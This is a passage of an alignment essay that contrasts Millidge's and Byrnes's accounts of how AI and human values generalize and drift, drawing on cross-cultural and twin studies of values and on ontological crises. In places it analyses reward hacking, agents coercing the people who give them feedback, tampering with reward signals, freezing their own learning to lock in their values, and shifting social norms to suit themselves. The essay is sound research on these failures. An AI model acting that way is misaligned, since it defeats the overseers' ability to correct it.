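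He also argues that an evaluator can give low scores to any input it is uncertain about. That would be sensible, but developers would have to build it in, since a network's default score for unfamiliar inputs may well be favorable.

Millidge thinks that morality comes largely from culture and that human values attach mainly to linguistic concepts. If he is right, the accountant's horror at a wrongful conviction would have much the same source as a reward model's low score for one. Millidge prefers the verbal, reasoned part of morality to the instinctive part, and says he would rather be ruled by a being with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen person.

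He does accept that a system trained to maximize a reward model's score could find the reward model's errors, especially if the system is much more capable than the reward model. So even if he is right about how values generalize, developers would need to limit how hard a system searches for high scores.

### Byrnes's reply

A language model can usually give a sensible opinion on whether some bizarre future technology would help people flourish. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that this doesn't test unfamiliar cases, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A real test would involve something as foreign to us as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. Nobody can write down such a case today without using ideas that are already in the training text. Researchers could get closer by training a model only on writing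 from before, say, 1900 and asking it about later inventions.

Byrnes also thinks people overestimate how well a concept such as "human flourishing" extends to new cases, because the phrase partly means "good". When someone asks whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel. Their answer comes from their innate reactions, so the concept seems to apply to every case. An AI system without those reactions has to rely on what it has learned to associate with the phrase.

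Millidge replied that models like Claude Opus already reason about fairly unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions, which probably come from a mixture of human writing and later training on written principles. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about this "kinda wrong" and wanted to consider it further. It is unclear whether intuitions learned from text can substitute for innate reactions in cases the text doesn't cover.

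He also worries that the human influence will shrink. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes the generally good behavior of language models to pretraining, when they learn to predict text. A model that sees people write "a" in some context during pretraining learns to write "a" there too. Brains don't work this way, because people imitate others only when they want to.

Byrnes illustrates the size of this influence with partly made-up numbers. Before any training, a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof. Pretraining raises that to 0.1%, and all the later training raises it to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten, or about 95% of the improvement.

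But later training can change which human habits survive. Suppose that after pretraining, a model has 30 habits that stay helpful for every one that turns into cheating when cheating is rewarded. Raters who see only helpful behavior can't tell the two kinds apart, so their feedback leaves the ratio at 30 to 1. If automatic tests then favor the second kind by 10% in every round of training, it catches up after about 36 rounds, since 1.1³⁶ is about 31. The real numbers are unknown, but later versions in the o3 experiments followed the grader's preferences more, which fits this worry. Byrnes thinks better training environments would help, but doubts they can remove the problem entirely.

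This kind of training changes the system that acts, so a separate reward model could keep what it learned from people. But developers score many tasks with automatic tests instead of a reward model, and a test of whether code runs does not measure fairness.

An AI system's own discoveries might also lead it to ideas that human text doesn't cover. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that public models could not yet build new knowledge on their earlier discoveries to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so the possibility is less remote. A proof checker can confirm each step of a mathematical proof, but nothing comparable can confirm that a new way to live is good if an AI system invents one.

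Millidge's argument is most convincing for questions people have already argued about at length, which include nearly everything the accountant cares about. Byrnes's argument is more convincing for questions nobody has thought of yet, and for systems that learn mostly from whether they succeed.

Human text helps value heads less than it helps reward models. KataGo's value head was trained without human judgments. A value head attached to a language model uses features learned from human writing, but its labels are the rewards that follow. If those rewards come from automatic tests of code, it learns to predict whether the code will pass.

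| Evaluator | Source of labels | Input representation | What supplies a verdict on an abstract case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, in Byrnes's theory | Innate signals, including reactions to other people | A world model learned from the senses and language | Learned predictions of innate signals, and social rewards that thoughts can trigger |
| Reward model built on a language model | Judgments by people or other models | Features learned from human text | Raters' judgments, extended through features shaped by written verdicts |
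| Value head | Rewards that the system later receives | Game positions, or a language model's features | A forecast of reward, which reflects justice only if the reward does |

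## How stable and how shared are people's abstract values?

Nobody has built an artificial agent that acquires values the way Byrnes thinks brains do, so people are the main evidence about how such agents turn out. Nearly everyone starts with similar innate signals. If those signals largely determine what people value, then people in different countries should value similar things and keep valuing them through ordinary changes in their lives. Millidge (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, thinks the connection is looser because the values people learn from culture and language can change and guide behavior independently of innate drives.

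### The same circle, different priorities

Most cross-national research on values uses a theory from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he distinguished ten types of value by the goals behind them: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Universalism means concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, so it includes the accountant's concern for foreign prisoners.

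Schwartz arranged the ten types of values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Universalism is opposite power, for example, because it is hard to protect everyone's welfare while trying to dominate them. The original evidence came from 97 samples in 44 countries. A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues found largely the predicted order in 15 samples from ten countries. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave a revised questionnaire to 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups.

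People can share this structure and still have opposite priorities. Suppose each value has an angle θ on the circle, and a person whose favorite value is at angle φ gives every value the importance

cos(θ − φ)

Two people with opposite priorities can both fit the circle of values perfectly. For example, one may rate universalism 1 and power −1, while the other reverses those ratings. If people's top values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between any two values across the population is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive for neighboring values and negative for opposite ones. The circle could therefore show only that people everywhere face the same trade-offs, even if they resolve them differently.

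Evidence on priorities has to come from people's ratings of how important each value is. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three datasets with about 169,000 people in all. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People almost everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity showed the pattern they would expect if each culture had its own shared values. Schwartz (2014), in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, adds that values vary much more within countries than between them.

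This agreement is a problem for the idea that each society constructs its values freely, but it doesn't prove that innate signals are the cause. Every society needs some cooperation and order, and people might learn to value both for that reason alone.

Some of the agreement may also come from broad wording. Two people can both call equality very important and disagree about who should be equal. The World Values Survey, which has run worldwide since 1981, asks about more specific matters, and countries' answers have moved apart. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Obedience is close to conformity, so this fits Fischer and Schwartz's exception. But variation between countries in how justifiable people consider homosexuality also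 more than doubled.

### Following people for twelve years

If everyone came to value security more by the same amount, the average would rise but nobody's rank would change. Researchers therefore measure changes in rank separately from changes in the average.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracked nine values among 1,599 people in the Netherlands, using seven surveys over 12 years. People's rank on a value in one survey correlated 0.53 on average with their rank in the next, where 1 means everyone kept their place. Over the full 12 years, the correlation was 0.44.

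These correlations look low, but most of the shortfall was already there after a year or two. Suppose people's ranks shift at a steady rate and every survey adds the same amount of noise. The correlation after t years is then

r(t) = q × sᵗ

where q is the reliability of the questionnaire and s is the stability of the values themselves from one year to the next. Consecutive surveys were two years apart on average, so the two correlations give q ≈ 0.55 and s ≈ 0.98. Without the noise, people's ranks would correlate about 0.80 over 12 years. This is a rough estimate, and it counts any passing mood as noise.

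Other studies suggest that measured stability depends on the questionnaire. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) used one designed for Schwartz's theory with 270 people aged 20 to 28. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports a correlation of only about 0.75 over six weeks.

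Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61 and was lowest in the youngest generation (0.48). But most people rank benevolence high and power low, so two strangers' rankings would also tend to agree. The 0.61 average therefore overstates how stable individuals are.

Average priorities change slowly with age. Among the youngest generation in the Dutch study, universalism rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale over 12 years, and stimulation fell by about half a point. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023) found in German surveys covering up to 26 years that all values kept changing until about age 40. With age, people cared more about others, security and tradition, and less about success and power.

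People who drop out of such surveys may have less stable values than those who stay. Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered every survey. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same Dutch panel but kept people who had missed surveys. In their sample of 10,860 people, they still found that universalism becomes relatively more important throughout adult life. But they found few differences between people born in different periods, whereas Leijen and colleagues found clear ones.

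The more a value matters to someone, the longer it seems to last. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. They found that a value was more stable in people who considered it important, but found no such pattern for personality traits. One possible reason is that people act more often on their most important values, which strengthens those values. If so, the accountant's job may help maintain the concern that led her to take it.

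When values change, they tend to follow the circle. In the four studies in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, a rise in one value came with slight rises in compatible values and slight falls in conflicting ones. *Value incoherence precedes value change* found that, among 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures, those whose values fit the circle poorly changed more afterward. This could mean that conflicting values are unstable, but it could also reflect random answering, since a child who ticks boxes at random will fit the circle poorly and appear to change a lot.

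### What twin studies can show

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. In the simplest version,

heritability = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins of that kind. If scores for tradition correlate 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, heritability is 0.40. The remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' similarity is attributed to growing up in the same home. The method assumes that homes and schools treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones, and would otherwise give too high a figure.

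Lake and colleagues cite twin research that found values to be about as heritable as personality traits, which one meta-analysis estimates are about 40% heritable. Results for moral attitudes are less consistent. In 2017, Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence that people's concern with matters such as harm, fairness and purity is heritable. In 2022, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates combined two twin samples and estimated heritability at about half for concerns with harm and fairness, and about two-thirds for loyalty, authority and purity.

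The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that such findings count against shard theory, an account by Turner and Quintin Pope in which values develop from a few crude innate rewards. He reasons that if genes only set up simple rewards and experience did the rest, the influence of genes should shrink as people grow up, but it often grows. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found a similar trend for helpful behavior between ages two and seven. The home that siblings share usually has little lasting effect.

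Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is very unlikely to have built in algebra. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how they are initially connected. In another example, Miller and his colleagues found in 2012 that the time people spend talking and texting on mobile phones is heritable.

Byrnes expects the influence of genes on values to grow with age. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that people differ genetically in the strength of their innate drives, and that they keep learning which ways of living suit those drives. For example, a girl whose drives would make authoritarian politics appealing may grow up in a home where nobody mentions it. As an adult, she meets more people and ideas, so she is more likely to find the politics that suits her.

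A simple model shows the effect. Let h be the attitude a child picks up at home and g the attitude that best suits her innate drives. After she has moved a fraction m of the way from one to the other, her attitude is (1 − m)h + mg. If h and g vary equally between people and are unrelated, and g depends only on genes, then

heritability = m²/((1 − m)² + m²)

The attitude's heritability rises from 10% when she has moved a quarter of the way to 90% when she has moved three-quarters, even though the attitude is learned throughout.

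Twin studies therefore make it less likely that parents fix a child's values for life, though they are consistent with values being learned. The smile the accountant's father gave her when she was nine may have mattered less than the people she later chose to admire. Byrnes points out that a parent might praise a child a few times a day, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might have thousands of them.

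Heritability also doesn't capture drives that everyone shares. As Moore and Shenk (2016) explain, it describes variation across a population, not what causes a trait in an individual. If everyone had an equally strong innate wish for approval, its heritability would be zero. Most twin studies compare people who grew up in the same country at about the same time, so they can't measure the effect of a different culture. In a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals.

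### Slavery and meat

Opinions about slavery changed enormously between the 17th and 19th centuries, although human genes changed very little. Millidge's claim that almost nobody had objected before then is somewhat too strong. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery was against nature, and the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned it in the fourth century. But slavery continued for well over a thousand years after these critics, even though slaveholders could see the suffering for themselves.

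Byrnes replied that movements always draw on motives people find innately compelling, such as compassion, spite, righteous indignation or the desire for power, whereas nobody campaigns over whether trees have an even number of leaves. He also thinks indifference needs no special explanation, because a learning system doesn't care about anything until something gives it a reason to. On his view, people could have an innate capacity for sympathy and still have been indifferent to slaves for a long time.

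That is a fair defense of the mechanism, but it doesn't help much in predicting what people will conclude. Abolitionists appealed to compassion, as in the potter Josiah Wedgwood's 1787 medallion of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Slavery's defenders could appeal to fear of revolt and loyalty to their own group, which are just as plausibly innate. Byrnes himself calls where people end up "perhaps underdetermined."

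Suppose a merchant values the profit from slavery at 0.2 and a slave's misery at −0.4 times c, where c is how strongly he thinks of the slave as a person. With c = 0.2, his score for slavery is 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12, and he approves. If a medallion or an argument raises c to 0.8, the score becomes 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12, and he disapproves even though his innate drives have not changed.

Millidge gives meat as a present-day example, because few people object to it even though farmed animals suffer. Most people who buy meat never see the animal, so this is weaker evidence that people are indifferent to suffering they can see. The example better supports the claim that culture affects whether people find eating meat acceptable. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Indian adults said they were vegetarian, a far higher share than in most countries. Many have religious reasons that go beyond concern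 for animals, so the same diet can come from different values.

Opinions can also change within a lifetime. Byrnes cites the American shift on gay marriage as evidence that adults go on learning. Support in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to 68% in 2025, so he exaggerates when he says that almost nobody opposes it now. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found that rules about everyday behavior have loosened more broadly. People who changed their minds about gay marriage may have valued fairness all along and only later decided that it applied here, in which case a questionnaire about broad values would have recorded them as stable.

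### Agreement among equals

People share much more than their innate signals. Everyone can be injured and spends years as a child depending on adults, so people unsurprisingly value security and kindness. Their societies also trade, conquer one another and spread religions. Samples from 67 countries therefore don't provide 67 independent pieces of evidence about what a human brain comes to value.

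Similar drives might not lead people to the same conclusions even if they had unlimited time to think. One reader of Byrnes's post gave only a 70% probability that most people would reach similar conclusions. People might disagree about how to reflect and how far to trust their feelings, and their innate rewards may differ in ordinary ways as well as in extreme cases such as psychopathy.

Roughly equal power also limits how badly people behave. Another reader argued that most people treat others well largely because they need trading partners and because the police catch many offenders. The reader cited the colonization of Africa and the United Fruit Company's conduct in Latin America, where the victims could do little to punish those who harmed them. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible, not that they are common.

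He also asked a chatbot to name rulers whom absolute power had not corrupted. Its suggestions included Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, who wrote that all people are kin but ruled an empire that depended on slaves.

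## Would a brain-like agent's values extrapolate predictably or drift?

A brain-like agent has hardwired rewards, a learned world model, and learned evaluators that score whatever the world model represents. People fit this description, but Byrnes is mainly concerned with an artificial version, which he calls brain-like AGI. Such an agent might think much faster than a person, edit its own code, and invent things that nobody has ever had feelings about. People's values are moderately stable over a decade or so, but because of these differences, that is only weak evidence about how stable the agent's values would be.

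### Three ways a verdict can change

As with reward models, suppose the agent's score for a situation x is

V(x) = w·h(x)

where h(x) is the activity of its concepts and w is the set of weights its evaluator gives them. Someone who tries pottery and loves it will want to do it again, because w has changed. Someone who learns that octopuses feel pain may enjoy eating them less even if w stays the same, because the sight of one now activates the concept of suffering. That is a change in h. And someone who hears for the first time about copying minds onto computers needs a verdict on a new x, although neither w nor h has changed yet.

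An agent's values drift when w or h changes. When the agent evaluates a new x, it is extrapolating, and its evaluation can be badly wrong even if w and h have not changed.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes attributes changes in w and h to two learning algorithms that run throughout life. One learns about the world from the senses, and the other adjusts desires to fit rewards. Designers can't turn off the first without making the agent useless, but they could turn off the second, permanently or in certain situations. Byrnes thinks the agent could still be very capable, because it can make plans without acquiring new desires.

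### Keep learning from the labels, or stop?

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the choice of whether to let the evaluator keep learning as a dilemma, and *Perils* doesn't recommend either option. If the evaluator keeps learning, it fits the labels more and more closely, including their flaws. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent could learn to value forcing people to give good feedback. If the evaluator stops learning, its weights stay fixed while the world model keeps changing, so the weights end up attached to concepts whose meanings have changed.

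Suppose designers want an agent to value human flourishing. The flourishing people in its training data are content and run their own lives. Both features have a strength of 1 and the label is 1, so the agent learns a weight of 0.5 for each feature. Then a company sells a brain implant that keeps people content whatever happens to them, and people with the implant stop running their own lives. The agent values such a life at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Nothing in its training determines whether that is too high or too low.

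If the agent keeps learning, its verdict will depend on where the labels come from. A detector of smiles and cheerful voices would give the implanted life a label of 1. The only weights that fit both kinds of life would then be 1 for contentment and 0 for running one's own life, so the agent would no longer see any loss in the implant.

If the agent had stopped updating its weights before the implant appeared, both would still be 0.5. But its world model could keep getting better at predicting people and start to represent their choices as products of hormones, upbringing and advertising. The feature for running one's own life might then respond to ordinary people with a strength of only 0.2. An ordinary life would score 0.6 instead of 1, barely more than the implanted life. If a stronger implant raised contentment to 1.3, the implanted life would score 0.65 and the agent would prefer it,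 even though neither weight had changed.

The agent that keeps learning is easier to predict in one respect, because it ends up close to maximizing its reward function. People can examine that function in advance, though they won't foresee every strategy the agent uses. An agent that stops learning keeps the desires it had when it stopped, which Byrnes points out could depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers used to start its training. But predictability is not enough, because an agent that we can predict will fit everyone with implants is worse than one whose verdict we can't guess.

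Byrnes is unsure how an agent with fixed desires would respond to something like the implant. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing until less cautious agents overtake it. It might also replace its confused concept of flourishing with new concepts that have no value attached, and become indifferent. He tends to expect blatant failures but admits he has no crisp argument for this. Others expect a future that is good but falls short of what was possible.

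### Locking in a particular value

The second dilemma in *Notes* is whether to make particular values permanent. If designers don't lock in the view that torture is bad, they can't work out what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock it in, they prevent some kinds of moral growth, and the result may break when the world changes. Designers in 1700 who locked in the prevailing morality would probably have preserved slavery.

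Locking in a value also constrains an agent less than it seems to. Designers might fix the weight on "torture" at −1, but the agent's world model still determines what counts as torture. If the agent concluded that simulated people feel nothing, it could, without violating the value, run simulations that we would find horrifying.

### When a better theory removes the thing that was valued

In the implant example, a better understanding of people weakened a concept the agent valued. An ontological crisis is a more extreme case, in which the new theory has no clear place for that concept. (An ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing.) *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its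 designers give it a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer defined.

An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers want changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal might tamper with it. His alternative is to translate the old goal into the new model:

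U′(s′) = Σₛ φ(s|s′)U(s)

Here U(s) is the value of a state s in the old model, and φ(s|s′) is the probability that the new state s′ corresponds to it. De Blanc's program looks for the φ that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. But if the agent had wanted the third of the four old positions, the same translation would make the new fourth position worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, and it is less clear that these values reflect what the agent "really" wanted.

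Colthurst (2013) objected that the value a translated goal assigns can stay flat over a range of new states and then jump. One reply was that φ uses probabilities, so the value can change smoothly. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case because both models contain a right end.

People who have been through a severe ontological crisis are hard to find. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2012, in a passage quoted in *Notes*, that even losing faith in God is a mild case, because the believer's world still contains a self, other people and inanimate matter. He suggested that people usually avoid such crises by keeping their everyday model for deciding what matters and consulting physics only when they need it. An artificial agent might not keep an everyday model. The LessWrong wiki's page on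 *ontological crisis* notes that such an agent might become harmless because it can no longer understand the world, or its preferences might change unnoticed until something goes wrong.

### Free will and temperature

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes argues that our ideas of manipulation and responsibility depend on a mistaken intuition that a person's will has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and the person presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will. But the better an agent can predict people, the less sense it makes to say their decisions start with them. He thinks an agent that had learned to dislike manipulating people might eventually find that the distinction between manipulation and good advice no longer matched anything in its world model.

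The accountant's values could be vulnerable in the same way. She cares about innocent prisoners, and their innocence matters to her because she thinks guilty people are responsible for what they did. If she came to believe that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, she might extend her concern to every prisoner, or lose her particular horror of wrongful convictions, even without a new label.

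Byrnes looked for a durable definition of manipulation but found none that solved his problem. One proposal is to penalize an AI system for changing what people want, but telling people true facts can also change what they want. Another is to ask whether people still act as agents, pursuing a predictable end by clever, unpredictable means, but someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could easily pass that test.

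Some concepts carry over from one theory to another, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when this is guaranteed. Take two chunks of gas at the same temperature. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, a property called redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other, a property called mediation. Suppose that two agents make the same predictions about the chunks, and that each has a concept that fully explains how the chunks are related. The first agent can be sure of recovering its concept from the second agent's, whatever that is, only if its own concept has both properties. If the properties hold approximately, so does the theorem.

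Switching to quantum physics may therefore disrupt de Blanc's agent less than he suggested, as long as both theories make nearly the same predictions about the gas. The result is less reassuring for flourishing. Before the implant, an observer could guess fairly well whether someone was flourishing from either their contentment or their control over their own life. Afterward the two conflict, so redundancy fails. *Perils* raises a related objection to relying on natural concepts: a new technology can change which concepts are natural. The theorem also covers only whether an agent can translate a concept, and an agent that can translate "manipulation" perfectly might still stop caring about it.

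### Would the agent protect its own values?

Shard theory gives one reason to expect stability. Turner and Pope argue that people's values form around things in the world, such as juice or friends, and influence which plans they choose. Someone who loves juice can foresee that a wire into the brain's reward circuit would leave them drinking less of it, so their love of juice counts against the wire. In general, an agent uses its present evaluator V₀ to choose between keeping its values and changing them. It keeps them if

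V₀(future if values stay) > V₀(future if values change)

even if the changed agent would be delighted with the result.

*Perils* describes a man in the middle of a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war. He would refuse a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. People also avoid experiences that might change them, as Byrnes does with cigarettes. An artificial agent could go much further by setting its own learning rate to zero or undoing an update it disliked.

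This protects bad values as well as good ones. It also works better for w than for h, because an agent that refused to learn anything that might alter its concepts would soon fall behind. The man can refuse the drug, but he can't easily avoid discovering that his idea of peace was confused.

Byrnes's main objection is that people often welcome changes in their values. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he traces this to Approval Reward. If a woman's friends and heroes admire people who grow and change their minds, she will want to do so too. An agent without Approval Reward has no such motive. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting that until it succeeds. By this argument, giving an agent humanlike social drives could make its values less stable than those of a ruthless agent.

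### Asking innate reactions again

In Byrnes's account, people decide whether something new counts as flourishing by consulting their innate reactions. *Perils* gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Whether that would be helpful depends on which part of helpfulness matters most, and people can partly answer the question by imagining how he would feel afterward. An agent with the same innate reactions might extend its values to new cases much as people do.

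For the implant, though, the answer depends on whose reactions the agent considers. Sympathy Reward would push the agent toward the implant because its users seem delighted. Approval Reward might push the agent away from it if the people whose opinion the agent values would be appalled. Designers would have to balance the two, and Byrnes says it is an open question how strong sympathy should be.

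Beren Millidge's argument that human values are mainly concepts learned through language raises a more basic objection. If he is right, innate reactions play only a small part in a person's judgments. Someone who rejects the implant may be drawing on novels about drugged societies and arguments about freedom. An agent with human drives but no human culture could then reach quite different conclusions, and the conclusions of an agent with both might still depend on which culture it learned from.

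### Do values pass through a narrow channel?

A 2026 essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels, such as those between Byrnes's two subsystems. If behavior depends on only about ten underlying quantities, an observer needs far fewer examples to work out what a person values. The essay uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number m of demonstrations that is enough to learn someone's goals:

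m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))²

Here k is the number of dimensions, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the person plans. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives approximately:

| Planning horizon | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

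Going from 1,000 dimensions to 10 reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of nearly 200. But the formula gives a number that is sufficient, and the essay treats it as the number needed. Complex values might take far fewer than 21 billion demonstrations to learn, so the table doesn't show that learning them is hopeless.

The essay also proposes a test in which people make many choices between pairs of options that involve values, and researchers measure how well the first N choices predict the rest. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should improve quickly up to roughly 150 choices and slowly after that. There is some evidence for low dimensionality in artificial systems. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) cites growing evidence that the structure of value in reinforcement learning tasks may be low-dimensional. The essay cites a study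 in which four components reproduced nearly all of the effect of training a language model on people's preferences.

One reader objected that a concept can take up only a few dimensions and still need a long description. A language model might represent "elephant" by a single direction in its internal activity, but sending an alien one number wouldn't explain what an elephant is. A direction for goodness likewise depends on everything else the model has learned. Another objection was that a simple reward function can still lead to complex values, because the learner also picks up complexity from its experiences.

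These objections matter especially for drift, because a narrow channel would make w easier to infer but wouldn't stop h from changing. The implant example had only two dimensions, but an observer who knew both weights exactly still couldn't have predicted the agent's later verdict without knowing how its concept of running one's own life would change. The essay adds that artificial agents may not have a narrow channel.

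### Why Byrnes leans toward continued learning

In July 2026, Byrnes took a tentative position on both dilemmas in *Notes*. He would mostly let the agent keep learning from its labels and mostly leave its values open.

One of his reasons is that people already live this way. Nobody can freeze humanity's values, and the dilemmas would apply to our future even if AGI were impossible. Another is that an agent with foresight could protect what it considers important, which human culture can't do because nobody is in charge of it. He also thinks designers can postpone part of the problem by building an agent that investigates the risks of advanced AI and explains its conclusions to people, so that it does much of its work before radical new technologies arrive.

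He finds both sides of each dilemma unacceptable, and he describes ruling out one plan after another until he is back where he started. Postponing new technology doesn't prevent every ontological crisis, because an agent can get into a severe one just by thinking hard about philosophy. His favorite plan is the advisory agent, but he expects it to fail.

Byrnes's reliance on foresight is also in tension with his argument in *6 reasons*. If Approval Reward creates no particular pressure to preserve values, an agent built around it may not use its foresight to preserve them. Byrnes could answer that people admire loyalty to some principles as well as open-mindedness, but then the agent would preserve whichever values the people it admires happen to hold firmly.

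Continued learning also needs labels that remain trustworthy. *Notes* includes a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, and the pessimist argues that people stay decent partly because they sometimes get caught and feel ashamed. A very powerful agent might never get caught. It could also gradually shift social norms toward what it wanted and then follow them faithfully. The optimist replies that an agent that cared about those norms would notice the pattern and object. Byrnes thinks the right balance of motives could prevent this failure, but he doesn't know how to find it.

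### An experiment that could test the dilemma

No experiment has tested a full brain-like agent, but researchers could start with a small one. They could put it in a simulated world with other creatures and hardwire rewards for a few concrete events, such as a creature's cry or a cheerful chirp. The agent would learn its world model and evaluators from scratch. During training, chirping creatures would always be healthy and free to move. The researchers would then introduce a device that keeps a creature chirping in a cage.

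Some agents' evaluators would keep learning throughout, some would stop before the device appeared, and some would learn only when an innate detector fired. In half of each group, the researchers would stop the world model from learning. In the other half, the world model would keep learning, and the agent would discover something disruptive, for example that each "creature" is really a colony of smaller ones. Before the test, the researchers would write down how they expected each agent to treat the caged creatures. They would repeat every condition with many random starting points.

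If w₀ and h₀ are the weights and concepts before the change and w₁ and h₁ are those after it, the change in an agent's verdict splits into two parts:

w₁·h₁(x) − w₀·h₀(x) = (w₁ − w₀)·h₀(x) + w₁·(h₁(x) − h₀(x))

The first part is drift in the evaluator and the second is drift in the concepts. In the implant example with learning stopped, the evaluator doesn't drift, so concept drift accounts for the whole fall in an ordinary life's score from 1 to 0.6. The researchers would have to match the agent's old concepts to its new ones, which could be difficult if the old ones no longer existed as distinct concepts.

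If Byrnes's first dilemma holds, agents that keep learning will come to accept the cage because the chirps reward them, and agents whose evaluators stopped learning will become erratic mainly when their world models keep changing. If the agents in the second group instead agreed with one another and with the written predictions, that would be evidence that values can survive a change of concepts. The researchers could also let some agents switch off their own evaluators' learning, and give half of those agents a reward for other creatures' approval. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, the agents without it should switch off learning sooner.
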